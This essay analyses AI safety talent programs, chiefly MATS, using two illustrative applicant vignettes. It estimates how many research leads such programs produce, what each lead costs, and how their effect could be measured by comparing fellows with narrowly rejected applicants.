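Marta, a statistician, has spent 12 years checking insurance models. She wants to know whether people who monitor AI agents stop noticing rare failures when most alarms are false. She has published four papers but has no record in AI safety. She can describe a project she closed after her own check contradicted the main result, and two safety researchers have agreed to take turns criticizing her work.

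During the trial, Marta's junior collaborator tells the program that she rewrites his analysis overnight without explaining why. The program raises this with her, and she starts going through the changes with him. In week ten, he finds a mistake in how she chose the test cases, and she thanks him and repeats the work. The two reviewers initially disagree about whether the question matters, but after discussing it, both are confident that it deserves a year.

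The program funds the pair for 18 months and adds a part-time research manager. Marta agrees to stop if, by month six, her monitors catch rare failures just as often when false alarms are common as when they aren't. Her old employer will hold her job for a year, and a team that tests AI agents has promised her an interview.

Idris has just finished a fellowship and a six-month extension. He is joint first author of a good paper, his mentor recommends him warmly, and a strong team has offered him a job. He wants to study whether a model's goals stay stable during training, a question his mentor doesn't work on. But he has never ended a project, and he can't yet describe a result that would prove him wrong.

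Idris turns out to be an excellent supervisor. His student learns quickly and always knows what to do next. In week nine, however, his measure gives opposite results on two runs of the same model, and he spends the rest of the trial adjusting it until the results match. Both reviewers are confident that he doesn't yet know what he is trying to measure.

The program advises Idris to accept the job and negotiate for one day a week to work on his own question. It invites him to apply again in nine months with an experiment that could refute his idea, and it pays the student for another month to write up why the two runs disagreed. Idris might have solved the problem sooner with a grant, so if his idea is right, the field may wait an extra year for the answer.

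## Counting the leads a program has produced

If Marta's project succeeds and Idris accepts his job offer, most programs would report both as alumni working in AI safety, though only Marta would be leading research. A funder can rarely learn from a program's published results how many research leads it has produced.

### What the usual figures count

MATS publishes more about its alumni than most programs do. It reported 631 alumni and most of the figures below in August 2026. The satisfaction rating is from 2025.

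| Figure | MATS's number | What a funder still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | 75% of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security | Whether they choose questions or direct anyone |
| Publications | Over 215 | Who chose the question |
| Citations | Over 17,000 | Whether a few popular papers account for most of them |
| Satisfaction | 9.4 out of 10 on average | What fellows did afterwards |
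| Co-founders of active startups | 10% | Whether they lead research, run operations or sell a product |
| Initiatives founded | Over 30 | How many do research, and who leads it |

In autumn 2025, MATS reported a higher placement rate, 80 percent, for people who had graduated before 2025. The two figures cover different groups, so the fall doesn't mean older alumni have left the field. Around the end of 2025, MATS counted 446 fellows. If 200 of them graduated that year and the rest stayed at 80 percent, the rate for the 2025 graduates would be about 69 percent. They had less time to find work, which may explain the whole difference.

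Citations, by contrast, rose from about 5,200 to over 17,000 in roughly a year, while the number of papers less than doubled. Older papers evidently gathered many new citations as the field grew, which can happen without any new leads.

MATS has also described its 10 percent figure in two ways. The August figure is for co-founders of active startups. In an earlier funding appeal, MATS wrote that 10 percent of its pre-2025 alumni had founded "AI safety orgs or teams". Someone who starts a team inside an existing company fits only the description in the appeal.

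A placement rate can combine different kinds of work. In an older survey, from 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programs, a response rate of 46 percent. It found that 78 percent of respondents were working on alignment, including 29 percent (about 21 people) who were doing independent research and may have chosen their own questions without directing anyone. MATS also counted posts on the online forum LessWrong as publications, and these were the most common kind.

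### The 2025 alumni survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. These could be a better source, but the public analysis of them has no named author and is not on MATS's own website. The front page, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), describes internal application data, mentor evaluations and survey answers. Another page, *10.0 process & design questions*, credits Sanyu with spotting a fault in an application form, and a person of that name runs the application process at MATS. The analysis therefore almost certainly comes from MATS staff or someone working with them, but MATS may not have checked or endorsed it. Notes such as "saved to project memory" suggest that an AI assistant wrote at least part of it.

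The survey analysis concludes that "professional connections" and a stronger résumé are the main ways alumni think MATS helped them, but its table puts research or technical skill first, with 32 mentions. A stronger résumé has 30, connections 24, and a mentor's reference 21. The conclusion holds only if one adds the last three together, which gives 75 mentions, some of them possibly from the same people. Skills also came ahead of credentials in the 2024 survey's question about what had helped people get through job interviews.

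The employment figures are even less reliable. According to the text, 50 to more than 80 percent of respondents in each cohort work at an AI safety organization, but the table gives 83 to 100 percent. The table also lists 50 to 100 percent of the same people as working at frontier AI companies. This includes all four respondents from the spring 2024 extension, although MATS's earlier follow-up had found only one member of that cohort at such a company. A coding error seems more likely than all four having been hired since.

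The analysis covers 106 of the 123 respondents and treats missing answers as "no", which makes publications and grants look rarer than they are. The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni are probably more likely to reply, which has the opposite effect. According to the analysis, the results should be treated as an upper bound. The analysis doesn't report who chooses questions, controls a budget or supervises others, so it can't be used to count leads.

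### An estimate for MATS

MATS does not appear to publish a full list of its 30 or more initiatives, but public sources name at least eleven organizations that its alumni founded or co-founded.

Three founders very likely met the four tests of a research lead for a year or more: Marius Hobbhahn at Apollo Research, Jesse Hoogland at Timaeus, and Paul Riechers at Simplex. MATS's *Paul Reichers* lists Riechers as an alumnus. Hoogland's freedom at Resolution and Riechers's at Astera are harder to judge, but both had already led a group.

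Five more organizations are doubtful cases. MATS credits Jessica Rumbelow with founding Leap Labs, but another executive led research there, so she may have run the company without directing its research. Decode Research was the only new organization to come out of the 2024 extension, and its co-founder's role is unclear. MATS lists Atla AI, Theorem and Workshop Labs as startups but doesn't say who sets their research questions.

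The remaining three don't count. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, whose testimonial appears in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, co-founded PRISM Eval and built an automated system for finding weaknesses in AI models. That system and Luthien's software are closer to products than to research agendas. A MATS alumna founded Athena, a mentorship program for women in AI safety research. All three may be more valuable than some research groups.

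That leaves about 19 unnamed initiatives. MATS limits its co-founder figure to active startups but not its count of initiatives, so some of these may have closed. They are also likely to include fewer research groups than the named ones, since programs tend to advertise their best-known successes. The low estimate below assumes that one in ten has a research lead from MATS, and the high estimate assumes half.

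Most of the uncertainty comes from alumni in other people's organizations. In 2025, MATS said that more than 200 alumni worked at places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. If each manager oversees 10 to 20 people, which Ryan Kidd of MATS said was usual at OpenAI, 5 to 10 percent of staff are managers. Alumni are younger than average, and many managers carry out someone else's agenda, so the low estimate assumes that 2 percent of these alumni are research leads. The high estimate assumes 10 percent, which would require alumni to be managers as often as other staff and all of those managers to choose their own research questions.

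| Where the leads are | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Eight named organizations | 3 | 8 |
| About 19 unnamed initiatives | 2 | 10 |
| About 200 alumni at companies, institutes and non-profits | 4 | 20 |
| Universities | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 43 |

The figures for universities are guesses. Many alumni go on to a PhD, but few have had time to finish one and start a laboratory.

MATS had about 446 fellows before 2026, so the range works out to between one lead per 50 fellows and one per ten. A figure near the middle, about 20 leads, would be one per 22 fellows. The spring 2024 extension had one co-founder among its 36 fellows, which is consistent with almost any rate in this range.

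MATS could quickly narrow the estimate by listing the initiatives, saying which are still active, and naming the person who chooses the research questions at each.

### People who would have led anyway

These leads took part in MATS, but MATS did not necessarily cause them to become leads. Founders give different accounts of its effect. Hobbhahn says Apollo would not exist without MATS. Hoogland thinks something like Timaeus's agenda would probably have existed anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year.

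The table applies three assumptions to the estimate. The first is generous to MATS and mostly accepts what the founders say. The other two come from studies of the academic awards described earlier. The better unsuccessful K99/R00 applicants sought independent grants about three-fifths as often as the winners, and about five-sixths of NIH postdoctoral fellows' papers would have appeared without the fellowship. Neither study measured research leads, but both are more realistic than a guess about how much a selective program changes.

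| Share who would have led anyway | Leads added, low | Leads added, high |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 7 | 32 |
| Three-fifths | 4 | 17 |
| Five-sixths | 1 or 2 | 7 |

In the 2024 survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have joined MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), warns that MATS may therefore be measuring whom it selects rather than what it does for them, because people that motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. This argument is plausible for placement but weaker for leadership, since people might be willing to come for free because they expect to find a mentor or co-founder they couldn't find alone.

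The table also treats the effect as all or nothing, which understates the value of a program that mainly helps people become leads sooner. Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS's main goal is to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. One could instead count the extra years of leadership. If MATS helped 20 people lead a year sooner, it added 20 years of leadership, as much as four new leads would provide in five years. Funders who expect very capable AI soon should value those early years more.

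### Other programs

Only names are available for most other programs, so every row of the next table, including the one for MATS, counts only people whom public sources identify. The high figure for MATS includes Sara Price, the former fellow who became a potential mentor at Anthropic.

| Program | Participants | Low | High | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 446 before 2026 | 3 | 9 | Who sets the questions at the newer startups |
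| Astra, first cohort | Not published | 0 | 3 | How independent the three are of their former mentors |
| PIBBSS | Over 73 fellows and at least 6 affiliates | 1 | 4 | Three of the four already held senior positions |
| Refine | 5 | 0 | 2 | Whether anyone directed other people |
| Catalyze Impact's pilot | 11 organizations | 0 | 4 | Whether the research groups are still active |

PIBBSS's one clear case is Adam Shai, who founded Simplex with Riechers. The table counts each founder once, under his own program.

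Anthropic's fellowship is missing because the company publishes a hiring rate but not how many former fellows lead research.

The ranges overlap too much to show which program is best. The programs also differ in how many participants they have had, how long ago those participants finished and what experience they had beforehand. MATS has the most known leads partly because it has had far more fellows than the others.

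### What one lead costs

A year's extension at MATS costs about $188,000 per fellow, including $8,000 a month for computing but not staff, office space or housing. If one fellow in 20 becomes a research lead, the extensions cost about $3.8 million per lead. Technical fellows in the cohort that starts in January 2027 can have up to $16,000 a month for computing. If that budget also applies during their extension, the cost is about $284,000 per fellow.

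| Fellows per lead | With $8,000 a month for computing | With $16,000 a month for computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.9 million | $2.8 million |
| 20 | $3.8 million | $5.7 million |
| 50 | $9.4 million | $14.2 million |

The cost per lead rises sharply when the count excludes people who would have become leads without the program. If three-fifths of the leads would have done so, a program that produces one lead per 20 fellows adds only one per 50, and each additional lead costs $9.4 million with the smaller computing budget. If five-sixths would have, each additional lead costs about $22.6 million.

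Some assumptions make these cost estimates too high. Many fellows spend less than their full computing budget, and an extension can last six months instead of twelve, which would halve its cost. In the appeal for its 2026 programs, MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, presumably for the main program alone. If the main program alone produced one lead per 20 fellows, each lead would cost $816,000. If every fellow also received a year's extension, each lead would cost about $4.6 million.

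Charging the program's whole cost to its leads is also unfair, because the other 19 fellows may write papers, join safety teams or find out quickly that research doesn't suit them. For a funder interested only in leads, though, $3.8 million is a useful comparison, because it would pay for nearly four of the three-person groups costed earlier. If capable people are already waiting for money, funding their groups is the cheaper way to get more leads.

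### Comparing fellows with people who just missed a place

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 talent programs, including MATS, Astra, PIBBSS and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one published its full cost per outcome. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has studied MATS's effects in detail, but it has not released the results.

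Programs could use the funding-line method that economists have used on academic grants, because they already score applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details. A program could look up what accepted and rejected applicants did next from public profiles and publications, without changing whom it admits. It would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data, and Thomas-Walters suggests adding a consent box to the application form.

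MATS would be a good program to start with. According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of the same unsigned analysis as the survey results, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. Mentors ranked 189 of them, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. Kidd has written that many rejected applicants are very proficient, including some with safety research experience, so the waitlisted applicants should be a reasonable comparison group.

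The order of applicants near the admission cutoff also seems to depend heavily on chance. In three earlier MATS cohorts, information from the applications explained only 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. One coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. These figures cover only admitted applicants, who are more alike than the applicant pool, so they don't show that selection is useless, but they do suggest that the last person admitted and the first person left out are often about equally good.

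MATS has no single admissions cutoff because each mentor ranks their own applicants. An evaluator would have to compare applicants within each mentor's list and record which rejected applicants joined Astra or another fellowship instead.

A reader of Thomas-Walters's audit who works on the training program ML4Good objected that comparing applicants near the admission cutoff leaves out the top participants. In that reader's experience, the top three often have more impact than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both can be true. A funder can use the comparison to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not whether the program should exist.

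A lottery would make the two groups more alike. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, that they would not accept weaker ones, and that time is too short to waste places. A small lottery could meet most of these objections. MATS has about 100 mentors per cohort and could ask each to name two applicants they cannot choose between, then toss a coin to pick one. Mentors with a clear favorite would take that person. If 40 mentors took part, each cohort would provide 40 well-matched pairs. Another reader suggested giving those who lose the draw a certificate saying that they had qualified. This would reduce the harm to them, but it might make the program's effect look smaller by helping them find work.

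### Judging the results after three years

Thomas-Walters proposes full-time work in AI safety after 18 months as the main outcome. Measuring that would test a program's placement claims but not show how many leads it produced. Kidd says MATS's most important results, such as new organizations and leading roles, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear after the program. Counting leads after three years would be safer, because a new lead will usually have needed a second grant and a second research question by then.

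Two outside judges could then score each of the four tests separately. For each person, the program would remove any mention of who got a place and give the judges a list of papers with and without the former mentor, the current budget and team, and short answers about who chose the last two projects. If each judge spent half an hour per person, scoring all 189 people would take 189 hours, which would cost little compared with a single extension.

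The judges should first score a few practice cases together. One reader, who had managed technical hiring in industry, described a panel whose members gave similar scores while looking for quite different things. The program should also publish its definitions before anyone sees the results, so that it can't decide afterwards that, for example, a popular newsletter counts as a research agenda.

Finding judges without ties to the program will be difficult. Thomas-Walters found that AI Safety Camp, another training program, was the only one of the 17 to have commissioned and published a full outside assessment. That assessment, Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, disclosed that their firm's directors were alumni of the camp. Kidd argues that a good evaluator also needs expertise in AI safety strategy, which is scarce. Judges do need that expertise to decide whether research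 reduces risk, but people from other fields could handle at least two of the tests, including finding out who controls a budget.

### How many people an evaluation needs

Research leads are rare, so a difference between two groups is hard to detect. The table shows roughly how many people an evaluator would need in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The last column assumes 63 people on the waiting list per cohort, as in summer 2026.

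| Outcome | Admitted | Narrowly rejected | People needed in each group | Cohorts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in AI safety | 75% | 60% | 150 | 3 |
| Research lead | 10% | 2% | 140 | 3 |
| Research lead | 10% | 5% | 430 | 7 |
| Research lead | 5% | 2.5% | 900 | 15 |

The last row is probably the closest to MATS's position. Even if MATS doubled people's chances of becoming a lead, it would need about 15 cohorts to show this reliably. That would take five years at three cohorts a year, plus three years to follow up the last cohort. In a single cohort, about six of the 126 people with offers and one or two of the 63 on the waiting list would be expected to become leads, so one person's career could change the ratio a lot.

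Programs could get an answer sooner by combining their data. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If programs followed one in five graduates and an equal number of narrowly rejected applicants, they would have 400 to 500 people in each group after a year and 900 after about two years. They would learn whether fellowships in general produce leads, but not which fellowships do it best.

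Evaluators could also score each person from zero to four by how many tests that person passes. If scores typically vary by about one point, they would need only about 175 people in each group to detect an average gain of 0.3 points. But a program could achieve that gain by helping many people become solo grantees, who choose their own questions and direct nobody. Evaluators would therefore have to publish the result for each test separately.
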